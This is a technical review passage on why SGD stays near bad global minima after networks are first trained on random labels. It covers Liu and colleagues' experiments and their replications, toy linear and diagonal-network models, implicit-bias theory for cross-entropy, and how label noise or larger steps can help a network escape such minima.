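| DenseNet-40 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 3.7 | 28.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 8.6 | 36.3 |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 26.8 |

From a random start, plain SGD moves about 0.9 to fit the correct labels and about as far to fit random ones. From the random-label start, it fits the correct labels perfectly after moving only about 0.2. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD changing the bad network just enough to get the training images right. The DenseNet results are consistent with this interpretation, since that network moved furthest under plain SGD and also lost the least accuracy.

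The last column exaggerates how far the weights moved, because it gives the distance relative to the size of the *final* weights, which weight decay makes small. A value of 12.4 for ResNet-18 is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11.4 times as large as the final ones, so it reflects a great deal of shrinking. Relative to the starting weights, ResNet-18 moved by about 1 with all three additions and by about 0.2 with plain SGD. The first distance is roughly five times the second, whereas the ratio in the table is about sixty.

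Some of this shrinking doesn't change the predictions. ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the output of each unit to a standard size, so multiplying the weights that feed into such a unit by a constant doesn't change what the network computes. The distances are good evidence that plain SGD stays near the random-label start, but much weaker evidence of how different the recovered network is.

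Liu and colleagues also measured the complexity of the final ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, using the Frobenius norm and two path norms, which combine the products of the weights along every route from input to output. With plain SGD, all three norms were larger after the random-label start than after a random start. With all three additions to SGD, the norms were smaller from either start.

The other test shifts each pixel of a test image by a small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. On all four image collections, these shifts caused more errors in the plain-SGD networks that began from random labels. This suggests their decision boundaries pass closer to the images, as in the toy example.

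### Earlier and later versions of the experiment

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) reported the basic result before Liu and colleagues did, in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*. They used a milder first phase, which they call random pretraining. They shuffled the labels of a chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training images, trained a five-layer convolutional network on them for 30 epochs and then trained it on the correct labels for 80 more. To compare networks that fitted the data equally well, they took the saved network from each run whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All of these networks had zero training error, but test error rose with the share of shuffled labels, from about 31% with none shuffled to about 40% with all shuffled.

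Liao and colleagues found about a third of the damage that Liu and colleagues saw with ResNet-18. The networks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a likely reason is that Liao and colleagues used a milder first phase, without making several masked copies of each image or requiring a perfect fit to the wrong labels. They also obtained worse networks without any wrong labels, by drawing the initial random weights from a wider distribution, so random labels are only one way of creating a starting point from which SGD finds poor solutions.

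Liao and colleagues also propose a way to tell these networks apart using the training set. Because the networks are homogeneous, dividing each layer's weights by their norm changes the loss but leaves the predictions unchanged. After this normalization, test loss was almost exactly a linear function of training loss, with $R^2 = 0.9998$ in one set of three-layer networks. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that classical generalization bounds are tight after all.

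However, a small gap between the normalized training and test losses does not guarantee a low error rate, though the normalized loss may help to rank minima. The product of the layer norms was between 4,000 and 11,000, so normalizing shrinks the outputs several thousandfold and leaves nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes. In the five-layer experiment, every normalized loss lay between about 2.299 and 2.302, just under the 2.303 that a network gets by giving every class equal probability, so training and test loss could hardly differ. A network trained on random labels stayed close to the line, although it made no errors on its training set and had chance-level accuracy on the test set.

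Coelho, Carvalho and colleagues repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues for the Reproducibility Challenge 2021, rebuilding it from scratch in JAX instead of PyTorch. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and confirmed that accuracy drops sharply when plain SGD starts from the random-label network, and recovers with all three additions. They did not have enough computing time to test the additions separately, so they did not check the result in the momentum row.

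The norm results replicated less well. Coelho and colleagues saw a similar trend in the Frobenius norm, but their values were around $10^5$ and the published ones around $10^{50}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can't exceed about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the published figure is unlikely to be the ordinary norm of a network's weights. It may be a product over layers. The path norms did not match the published pattern at all. These discrepancies weaken the evidence that the bad networks are more complex by these measures, but they don't affect the accuracy results.

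They also found that the original code differs slightly from the paper's description. It sets one colour channel of a chosen pixel to zero and leaves the other two, which produces red, green and blue specks instead of black ones. They kept this behaviour in their version, so the accuracy results hold for the code that Liu and colleagues ran.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) used the same method to produce a network with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. The researchers started from this bad minimum to test whether random noise in the labels would move the network out of it, and in their experiment it did.

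Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, extended the experiment to adversarial training, which makes networks robust by training them on images with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. The most common version failed to learn random labels at all, so they used TRADES, which trains on the original images and adds a penalty when the predictions for an image and its altered copy differ. On CIFAR-10, plain SGD again did worse from the random-label start than from a random initialization. With momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the two starts led to nearly the same test accuracy. The TRADES penalty favours stable predictions, but it did not undo the bad start without these additions.

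### Regularization or larger steps

Liu and colleagues conclude that regularization changes the whole landscape through which SGD moves and makes simple solutions easier to find, rather than only choosing among solutions that fit the data equally well. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights throughout training, even while the network still fits the data badly. They submitted the paper to NeurIPS in 2020 as "Explicit Regularization is Stronger than Implicit Bias". Three of the four reviewers favoured accepting it, but the meta-review suggested weakening the claim to "can be stronger", and the paper appeared under its present title.

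The fourth reviewer objected that bad global minima were not new, citing the memo by Liao and colleagues and the same group's later work on the scale of the initial weights. The reviewer was right that such minima were already known. Liao and colleagues had also trained networks on random labels and then on correct ones, and they showed that the damage grew with the share of wrong labels. The paper by Liu and colleagues was new in showing a much larger drop in performance on new data, covering a wide range of networks and image collections, and testing what makes a network recover.

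The reviewer also objected that Liu and colleagues used only one setting for momentum and weight decay in those tests, although too little weight decay might leave a network stuck and too much might keep it from fitting the data. They answered that they had tuned only for fast convergence. The reviewer found this hard to reconcile with the training curves, in which plain SGD reached a perfect fit sooner than SGD with the additions.

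The curves also suggest another explanation. With all three additions, training accuracy stayed below 100% for many epochs while the learning rate was still high, and so many large steps could themselves have moved the network away from its starting point. A high learning rate at the beginning of the second phase, followed by a lower one, might have worked without any regularization.

Another reviewer had a similar concern about the learning-rate schedule and asked for runs at a constant rate. A minimum reached with small steps at the end of the first phase might be easily lost when the second phase begins with large steps. The plain-SGD results partly address this concern, because those networks remained bad even though the standard schedule begins at a learning rate of 0.1. The same reviewer asked whether the masked pixels are necessary. The results of Liao and colleagues suggest that some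 damage can occur without them, but damage on this scale may require them.

The meta-review added that weight decay can act like a higher learning rate when a network uses batch normalization. Halving the weights that feed into a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights. At the same learning rate, a step is then twice as long and the weights are half as large, so the step's relative effect is four times as large. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which increases the effective step size.

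The momentum and weight-decay rows therefore cannot separate the two explanations. Data augmentation is better evidence for regularization, since it does not enlarge the steps in either of these ways and raises the result from 56.0% to 89.4% by itself. But it also keeps presenting altered images that the network has not yet fitted, so SGD continues to change the weights. The experiments establish that plain SGD on a standard schedule does not repair the damage, but the momentum result is evidence that explicit regularization is not the only thing that can. Liu and colleagues did not compare many learning rates with plain SGD from the same random-label start, which would have been the natural test.

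### When training on random labels helps

Random labels do not always harm later training. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that networks first trained on randomly labelled images very often trained faster on other images from the same collection than networks starting from scratch. The benefit is in speed, so this finding conflicts less with the results above than it seems to. In their opening example, VGG16 learned 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then 25,000 others with correct ones. The second round was faster or slower than training from scratch depending on the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes, but final test accuracy was lower in both cases. The set-ups also differ in ways that may explain why one group saw mostly help and the other mostly harm. Maennel and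 colleagues changed the images between the two phases, scaled the weights back to their original size and used momentum of 0.9, while Liu and colleagues kept the same images, did not rescale the weights and, in the runs that stayed bad, used no momentum.

Maennel and colleagues traced the gain in speed to the early layers. They proved, for idealized Gaussian inputs, that training on random labels makes the first-layer weights vary along the same directions as the input data. These directions depend only on the images, so they remain useful when the labels change. To check this, the team skipped the random-label phase and used the image statistics to draw initial weights with the same kind of variation. In a small convolutional network, initializing three layers this way raised test accuracy after 1,000 training steps from 53% to 56%.

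The harm arises in the later layers. In the runs that slowed down, many units in those layers stopped responding to most images as soon as the second round of training began, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem.

Some evidence from a different setting suggests that training on random labels first can also improve final accuracy. In *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training*, Pondenkandath, Alberti and colleagues (2018) trained a network to memorize random labels for one collection of videos and then to recognize actions in another. Accuracy on the Kinetics collection, which has 400 kinds of action, rose from 35.0% to 40.2%. On two smaller collections, the gains were 1.7 and 0.8 points. Using correct labels in the first phase gave 69.8% on Kinetics, a much larger gain. The baselines were also low, and Pondenkandath and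 colleagues call the experiments preliminary. As in other cases where random labels help, the data changed between the phases, so the network couldn't keep its memorized answers and correct only the wrong ones.

Another condition may be whether altered copies of an image share a label. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, tested what ResNet-18 learns about CIFAR-10 images from random labels. For each test image, they found the 20 training images that the network represented most similarly and predicted the class from their correct labels. An untrained network scored 40.6%. After training on random labels without data augmentation, the score fell to 12.4%, barely above guessing. The first layers lost little, and most of the damage was in the deeper ones, which agrees with what Maennel and colleagues saw.

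The next experiment used strong data augmentation and gave all altered copies of an image the same random label. The network still memorized the labels perfectly, but its test score rose to 76.2%, not far from the 83.6% it reached with correct labels and no augmentation. To fit so many copies, it had to learn which features stay the same when a picture is cropped or recoloured, and those features are useful for recognizing objects. Only the last few layers stored the random labels.

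Liu and colleagues instead gave each copy its own label, so their network could fit the data only by treating copies of the same picture differently. This may be why their random-label start was so damaging. But the score of 76.2% from Anagnostidis and colleagues measures the quality of the features, so we cannot infer from it whether plain SGD would recover fully from such a start.

Some results remain hard to reconcile. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report that pretraining with noisy labels led SGD to different minima, which rely on a broader and more complex set of features, "without hurting performance". A workshop abstract, *Learning from setbacks*, starts from the conflicting results of Liu's and Maennel's teams and proposes to look for the conditions that decide the outcome in models simple enough to analyse.

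A theorem in *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) guarantees that training still converges in one such simple case, where it begins on a small set with random labels and continues with correct labels on the whole distribution of data. In the second phase, fitting the training data and doing well on new data are the same thing, so no bad global minimum can exist. Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of images in their second phase, so the theorem does not apply to their experiments.

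## Why does plain gradient descent stay close to a bad starting point?

Plain gradient descent changes a network only while the network still makes errors on the training images, and only in directions that affect its outputs on those images. Whatever random-label training has left in the other directions remains and can still worsen predictions on new images. Both effects are easiest to see with the squared loss, which can reach exactly zero, unlike cross-entropy, which needs separate treatment.

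### No gradient at an exact fit

Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's output for training example $i$ and $y_i$ the target. The squared loss on that example and its gradient are

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_i(\theta) - y_i\right)^2, \qquad \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = \left(f_i(\theta) - y_i\right)\nabla f_i(\theta).$$

The gradient of the loss on example $i$ has the error $f_i - y_i$ as a factor, so it is zero when the network fits that example exactly, however badly the network performs on other inputs.

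Now write $L$ for the average loss over all examples and $L_B$ for the average over a random batch. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* splits each SGD step into a gradient part and a noise part. Without label noise, the step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla L(\theta_k) - \eta\left[\nabla L_B(\theta_k) - \nabla L(\theta_k)\right].$$

When the network fits every example exactly, every $\nabla \ell_i$ is zero, so $\nabla L$ is zero and $\nabla L_B$ is zero for every batch. SGD then has no gradient or noise to move it, so it stays at that minimum, whether it is good or bad.

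*Ill-Posedness and Optimization Geometry for Nonlinear Neural Network Training* (O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas, 2020) derives the gradients for a network with one hidden layer and distinguishes two kinds of point where the total gradient is zero. At an exact fit, all the errors are zero, so every batch has zero gradient and SGD stops moving. At the other kind of point, errors remain but their contributions to the gradient cancel. A random batch usually upsets this cancellation, so SGD keeps moving and may escape.

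The noise also starts to shrink before the fit is exact. The squared length of $\nabla\ell_i$ is $2\ell_i\lVert\nabla f_i\rVert^2$. If the loss on an example falls by a factor of 10,000 while $\nabla f_i$ stays about the same size, the length of $\nabla\ell_i$ falls by a factor of about 100.

Curvature does not move gradient descent away from a bad minimum either. At an exact fit, the matrix of second derivatives is the average of the products $\nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top$, so its rank is at most the number of outputs the network must match. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 images times ten classes, or 500,000. The small Inception network from the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 parameters, which leaves at least 1.1 million directions in which the loss is flat to second order. Better solutions may lie in those directions, but gradient descent does not move toward them because the gradient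 is zero at an exact fit.

Momentum can't start a network moving from an exact fit, because it only accumulates gradients, which are all zero there. Weight decay can, because it shrinks the weights even when there are no errors. Data augmentation can too, if the network does not yet fit the altered images.

All this explains why SGD stops at a bad minimum once it gets there, but not why it gets there from a random-label start, where the network is wrong on about nine in ten of the correctly labelled images and the early gradients are large.

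### What the training inputs leave untouched

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the input $(x_1, x_2)$ can be thought of as an image with two pixels. The only training example is the input $(1,1)$ with label 1.

Under squared loss, the gradient is the error times the input, which here is a multiple of $(1,1)$. Every step therefore changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_1 - w_2$ never changes.

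We can imitate the random-label start in this model by masking one pixel at a time:

1. Suppose the masked copy $(1,0)$ gets the random label $+1$ and the copy $(0,1)$ gets $-1$. Training from zero fits both with $w = (1,-1)$.
2. Now switch to the true example. The prediction for $(1,1)$ is 0 and the target is 1, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until they sum to 1. It stops at $w = (1.5, -0.5)$.

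Training on the true example from zero would have ended at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both solutions fit that example exactly, and they differ by $(1,-1)$, the weights the model learned from the random labels. For a new input such as $(0.2, 1)$, the good solution predicts 0.6 and the bad one predicts $-0.2$, which has the wrong sign.

For linear models in general, gradient descent on the squared loss finds the exact solution closest to its starting point. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) presents this standard fact before proving a theorem on deeper models. Zero is a good starting point because the solution closest to it is the smallest one. If training starts at $(1,-1)$ instead, the closest solution is still mostly $(1,-1)$.

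Weight decay removes the leftover part. At each step it multiplies both weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength, so their difference shrinks by the same factor. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, less than 1% of the difference remains after 5,000 steps.

Suppose we augment the data in the second phase with the two masked copies, this time both with the correct label 1. The inputs now point in more than one direction, so they determine both weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$ and $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$, whose only solution is $(2/3, 2/3)$.

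| Second phase | Result from $(0,0)$ | Result from $(1,-1)$ | Predictions for $(0.2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True example only | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | 0.6 and −0.2 |
| With weight decay, in the long run | $(0.498, 0.498)$ | $(0.498, 0.498)$ | 0.6 from both |
| With correctly labelled masked copies | $(0.667, 0.667)$ | $(0.667, 0.667)$ | 0.8 from both |

With the copies, the model can't fit all three examples exactly. It predicts $4/3$ for the original and $2/3$ for each copy. Some error always remains, so the batch noise never disappears.

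The masks are essential in this model. If we had given the random label $-1$ to the unmasked input $(1,1)$, the first phase would have ended at $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and the second would have moved back through zero to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the same point it reaches when it starts from zero. Training on the same inputs with wrong labels changes the weights only in directions that the second phase can correct. Training on masked copies also changes them in directions that the original image does not affect, which may be why the start that Liu and colleagues built was so harmful.

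### How well the linear account fits real networks

The measured distances agree with this explanation in one respect. Plain SGD moved most of the networks only about 0.2 from the random-label start, compared with about 0.9 from a random start.

Training on the correct labels did not bring ResNet-18 closer to its original random weights. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report that its distance from those weights was 0.873 at the end of the random-label phase and 0.879 after training on the correct labels. If the second phase had moved the network back along the same line as the first, the distance would have fallen to about 0.67. If the second movement was at right angles to both the first movement and the weights themselves, the distance would be 0.879, which matches the measurement. The right-angle calculation also comes within 0.003 of the measured distance for the other three networks.

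In the two-weight model, the second movement is also at right angles to the first. This agreement is weak evidence for the mechanism, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But a nearly perpendicular second movement does make it unlikely that SGD unlearned the random labels by retracing its path.

Two other results don't fit the linear model. Momentum alone was enough for a nearly full recovery, but in the linear model it can't help, because a sum of multiples of $(1,1)$ is another multiple of $(1,1)$. Step size doesn't change the model's end point either, as long as training converges. Liao's team also found lasting damage from shuffled labels without masking, where the linear model predicts no harm.

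The likely reason is that a network's features change during training. In the linear model, an example always pushes the weights along its input, whereas in a network it pushes them along $\nabla f_i(\theta)$, which depends on the current weights. After random-label training, the same image pushes on different combinations of weights than it did at the start, so the second phase can't exactly reverse the first, even on unmasked images.

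Most networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. An image that leaves a unit at zero contributes no gradient to that unit's weights. If random-label training leaves a unit at zero for every training image, new images may still activate it, but plain SGD can't change its incoming weights until earlier layers change enough for a training image to activate it again.

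### Lazy and rich training

How far the features change depends partly on the size of the weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study the two extremes. In the kernel regime, also called lazy, the weights move so little that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the start $\theta_0$:

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \nabla f(\theta_0, x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

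The directions $\nabla f(\theta_0, x)$ are then fixed, and the two-weight example applies with these directions in place of the inputs. Training produces the old function plus the smallest correction that fits the training data, and the directions determine how the correction's size is measured. From a random-label start, the old function gives more or less arbitrary answers on new images, and the correction overrides them only where the training images influence it.

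Large weights favour lazy training. Suppose a network's output is the product $ab$ of its two weights and has to rise by 1. If $a = b = 10$, raising each weight by 0.5% is enough, but if $a = b = 0.1$, each must grow about tenfold. In a homogeneous network with $D$ layers, multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ makes the output $\alpha^{D-1}$ times as sensitive to a given change in the weights, so larger weights need to move less. Greater width has a similar effect because the change can be spread across many units.

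This argument assumes that the output has to change by a fixed amount, which is doubtful after training on random labels. The network then gives high scores to wrong classes, and the higher those scores are, the more the output has to change. Large weights alone therefore do not guarantee that the weights move only a small distance relative to their size.

Batch normalization provides another route. Doubling the weights that feed into a normalized unit cuts the relative effect of a step to a quarter, the reverse of the weight-decay argument in the reviews of the paper by Liu's team. Training without weight decay also makes these weights grow. Scaling them doesn't change the loss, so their gradient $g$ is at right angles to them, and by Pythagoras each step gives

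$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

A long first phase on hard, random labels could therefore leave the second phase with much smaller effective steps. Maennel's team scaled the weights back between the phases and often saw faster training afterwards, which fits this explanation, though they also changed the images.

The distances suggest that ordinary training of these networks is not lazy, since a movement of 0.9 is almost as large as the final weights. A movement of 0.2 is closer to lazy, but not negligible. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the directions $\nabla f_i$ change during the second phase, which would be a direct test.

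### The opposite extreme: small weights

At the other extreme, which Woodworth and colleagues call the rich regime, the weights start small and the features change a great deal. The team solved a simple case exactly, the diagonal linear network. Its prediction is $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$, as in a linear model, but training adjusts other weights $w_+$ and $w_-$, from which it gets

$$\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2.$$

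All these weights start at the same value $\alpha$, so every $\beta_i$ starts at zero whatever $\alpha$ is. The team proved that if gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches an exact fit, that fit minimizes a function $Q_\alpha$ of $\beta$ among all exact fits. When $\alpha$ is very large, this is the fit with the smallest sum of squares $\sum\beta_i^2$. When $\alpha$ is very small, it is the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum|\beta_i|$, which usually has many zeros.

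A single training example with input $(1,2)$ and label 2 shows the transition. The theorem gives $\beta_i = 2\alpha^2\sinh(\nu x_i)$, where $\nu$ is the number that makes the prediction equal the label.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | Solution $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ |
|---|---|
| Very large | (0.40, 0.80) |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) |

Every row fits the example exactly. If the true rule uses only the second input, with coefficient 1, only the small starts come close to it. When only a few of $d$ inputs are relevant, the number of examples training needs grows with $\log d$ from a small enough start, but in proportion to $d$ from a large one.

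The balance between the starting weights within each unit matters as well as their scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds that strong imbalance pushes training towards the lazy regime even when the scale is small.

Rich training can also fail to erase a bad start, as we see when we repeat the masked-pixel experiment in a diagonal network with a tiny $\alpha$. The first phase again gives $\beta = (1,-1)$. In the second phase, gradient flow multiplies $\beta_1$ by some factor and divides $\beta_2$ by the same factor, so their product stays at $-1$ while their sum has to reach 1. The result is $(1.618, -0.618)$. The difference between the two coefficients has grown from 2 to 2.236, so the random labels have a stronger lasting effect than in the linear model, even though the features have changed.

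The second phase loses the benefits of a small start here because the weights are no longer small when it begins. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut describe the general pattern for deep diagonal networks, in which training converges to the solution closest to the start, measured by a Bregman divergence. This divergence is the gap between a curved function and its straight-line approximation at the start. For two layers, it depends on the ratios between old and new coefficients, which is why the example multiplies and divides instead of adding.

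The result also extends from gradient flow to gradient descent and SGD with steps of realistic size. Finite steps have the same effect as shifting the starting point slightly, by an amount at most proportional to the step size. In these models, then, moderate steps change how the solution depends on the starting point but don't remove that dependence.

Woodworth and colleagues found that even in this simple model, the solution gradient flow reaches differs from the exact fit whose weights are nearest to the start in ordinary distance. The small distances in the image experiments are therefore a useful sign that a network has stayed near its start, but we can't use them to predict which nearby solution SGD will reach.

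### Cross-entropy never quite stops

For two classes, let $q$ be the score of the correct class minus that of the other. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-q})$, and its gradient is $\nabla q$ multiplied by $-1/(1+e^{q})$. At $q = 10$ this factor has magnitude about 0.000045, which is tiny but not zero, so a network at a bad minimum keeps moving as long as training continues.

For linear classifiers, it goes to a good place. Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data, from *any* starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

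$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. For almost all data sets the remainder $\rho(t)$, which includes the influence of the start, stays bounded. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of the weights, which alone determines the predicted class, eventually forgets where training began.

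The two-pixel example shows how long this can take. Training starts at $w = (c, -c)$ and uses the input $(1,1)$ with cross-entropy loss. The difference between the weights still never changes, but their sum $s$ now keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of twice the learning rate times the number of steps. The bad weight $w_2 = s/2 - c$ becomes positive once $s$ exceeds $2c$. With a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 290 steps for $c = 2$ and about 2.4 billion for $c = 10$. For comparison, the second phase on CIFAR-10 lasted about 137,000 steps.

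In general, after $t$ steps, the error in the direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. Halving the error in direction therefore requires squaring the number of steps. For example, going from a thousand steps to a million halves this error but reduces the loss by a factor of a thousand.

Deep homogeneous networks drift even more slowly, and where they end up is less certain. Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee a perfect fit, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The normalized margin is the smallest margin on any training image after scaling the weights to length 1. In a network of $L$ layers, the length of the weights grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. With 18 layers, the length grows by only about 4% between a thousand steps and a million.

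Lyu and Li observed this in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the normalized margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs. Training at a fixed rate for a few hundred epochs, as in most image experiments, would produce little of that increase.

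Training for longer might not be enough. The limit in their theorem is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but non-optimal points can satisfy these conditions too. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that gradient flow can converge to such points in ReLU networks. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches the direction with the largest margin. But for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they constructed a training set on which gradient flow from a random start has a positive probability of converging to a point that is not even locally optimal. In their illustration, one unit's weights grow without limit while the other's stay constant throughout training, although using that other unit would have given a larger margin.

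More recent theorems make the dependence on the start explicit. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives conditions on the initial weights and step size under which gradient descent reaches one particular direction, and examples of other starts where the guarantee fails. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the KKT results to Adam and Muon, two widely used alternatives to SGD. Its guarantee is also first-order, so it doesn't ensure escape from a bad start.

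These theorems are therefore consistent with the existence of bad global minima. The margin can keep rising throughout training, and the network can still fail on new data at any point when someone would realistically stop.

### How long a network remembers its start

There is no exact theory for real convolutional networks, but in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how long the initial weights continue to affect a network. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from random weights of 25 different sizes, with ten seeds each. With plain SGD at a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% for every size. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, close to what ResNet-18 reached from the random-label start. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs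 left the gap essentially unchanged, so it was not due to too little training.

A network with output $ab$ shows what preserves the memory and what erases it. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, one step of gradient descent changes $a$ by $-\eta g b$ and $b$ by $-\eta g a$. Squaring and subtracting gives

$$a_{\text{new}}^2 - b_{\text{new}}^2 = \left(1 - \eta^2 g^2\right)\left(a^2 - b^2\right).$$

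For infinitely small steps, the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Finite steps shrink it, but only in proportion to the square of the learning rate, and they stop shrinking it at an exact fit because $g$ is then zero. Weight decay multiplies the imbalance by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ at every step, whether or not errors remain. This tiny model's predictions depend only on $ab$, so the example shows that the weights retain information about the starting point, not that the predictions do. In the ResNets, the starting point also affected test accuracy.

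Das and colleagues use this model to argue that forgetting under weight decay is better measured by $\lambda$ times the sum of all the learning rates used than by the number of epochs. In their ResNet, a value of about 0.94 still left a gap of 17.4 points between the best and worst initial sizes, while a value of about 4.7 reduced it to less than 1 point. Accounting for the gradual lowering of the learning rate during training would roughly halve both values. Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, reduced the gap to 4.3 points without weight decay.

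The same sum helps explain the recovery from random labels. In the ResNet-18 runs with weight decay but no momentum, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, and the sum over the standard schedule is about 3.1. Any part of the weights that the training images did not affect would shrink to $e^{-3.1}$, or about 4%, of its original size, which is consistent with these runs' large but incomplete recovery. Momentum makes the steps up to ten times longer, which raises the sum to about 31 and leaves almost nothing of the unaffected part. This fits the full recovery of the runs with both weight decay and momentum.

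The agreement is encouraging but rough. Das and colleagues derived these sums for linear and scale-invariant models and use them to organize their results, but don't prove that the sums hold for real ResNets. The sum for weight decay also can't explain why momentum worked almost as well without weight decay.

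## Can noise or larger steps move a network out of a bad minimum?

Both noise and larger steps can move a network out of a bad minimum, but only under conditions that bad minima do not always meet. Adding fresh random errors to the labels moved a ResNet-18 from a bad minimum with 48% test accuracy to within 1% of the accuracy ordinary SGD reaches. A larger learning rate makes gradient descent leave a minimum that is too sharp for that rate, which may partly explain why networks recovered from the random-label start.

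### Noise that survives a perfect fit

Plain SGD stops at an exact fit because every example's gradient is zero there. Label-noise SGD adds a fresh random amount $\epsilon_i$, either $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to each label in the batch at every step. At an exact fit under squared loss, the gradient on example $i$ is then

$$(f_i - y_i - \epsilon_i)\nabla f_i = -\epsilon_i \nabla f_i.$$

The label noise averages to zero over many steps, but each step still moves the parameters. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that SGD with this noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a training set with two copies of every example, one labelled $y+\sigma$ and the other $y-\sigma$. No network can fit both copies, so the errors never disappear.

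The two-weight network with output $ab$ shows how noise that averages to zero can still move the weights in a consistent direction. Suppose the target is 1, so $(2, 0.5)$ and $(1, 1)$ both fit exactly. Each step multiplies the imbalance $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Label noise keeps $g^2$ at about $\sigma^2$ on average even at an exact fit, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it halves about every 27,000 steps, and the weights drift from $(2, 0.5)$ towards $(1, 1)$ while their product stays near 1. Doubling the learning rate makes this drift four times as fast.

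In this network, the curvatures of the loss at an exact fit sum to $a^2+b^2$. This sum falls from 4.25 at $(2, 0.5)$ to 2 at $(1,1)$, so the noise has moved the weights to a flatter minimum.

### The theorem and its proof

Damian, Ma and Lee proved a much more general version in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. Label-noise SGD approximately follows gradient descent on a different loss,

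$$\tilde L(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. The regularizer $R$ depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its eigenvalues $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the curvatures along perpendicular directions, and its trace is their sum. The exact formula is

$$R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \log\left(1-\frac{\eta h_i}{2}\right) = \sum_i\left(\frac{h_i}{4} + \frac{\eta h_i^2}{16} + \dots\right).$$

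For small steps, $R$ is close to a quarter of the trace. Larger steps add a penalty on the sharpest directions. At $\eta = 0.1$, a minimum with curvatures 10 and 10 has $R = 6.9$, while one with curvatures 19 and 1 has $R = 15.2$, although both have a trace of 20.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Near a minimum, the noisy labels push the parameters away and the slope of the loss pulls them back. The parameters therefore jitter around the minimum, following what is known as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. For small steps, the variance of this jitter settles near $\lambda/2$ in every curved direction.
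2. Jitter with variance $\lambda/2$ along a direction of curvature $h$ raises the average loss by $\tfrac12 h \cdot \tfrac{\lambda}{2} = \lambda h/4$. Added over all directions, this gives $\lambda/4$ times the trace. The average loss is therefore lower where the curvature is lower, and the parameters drift that way.
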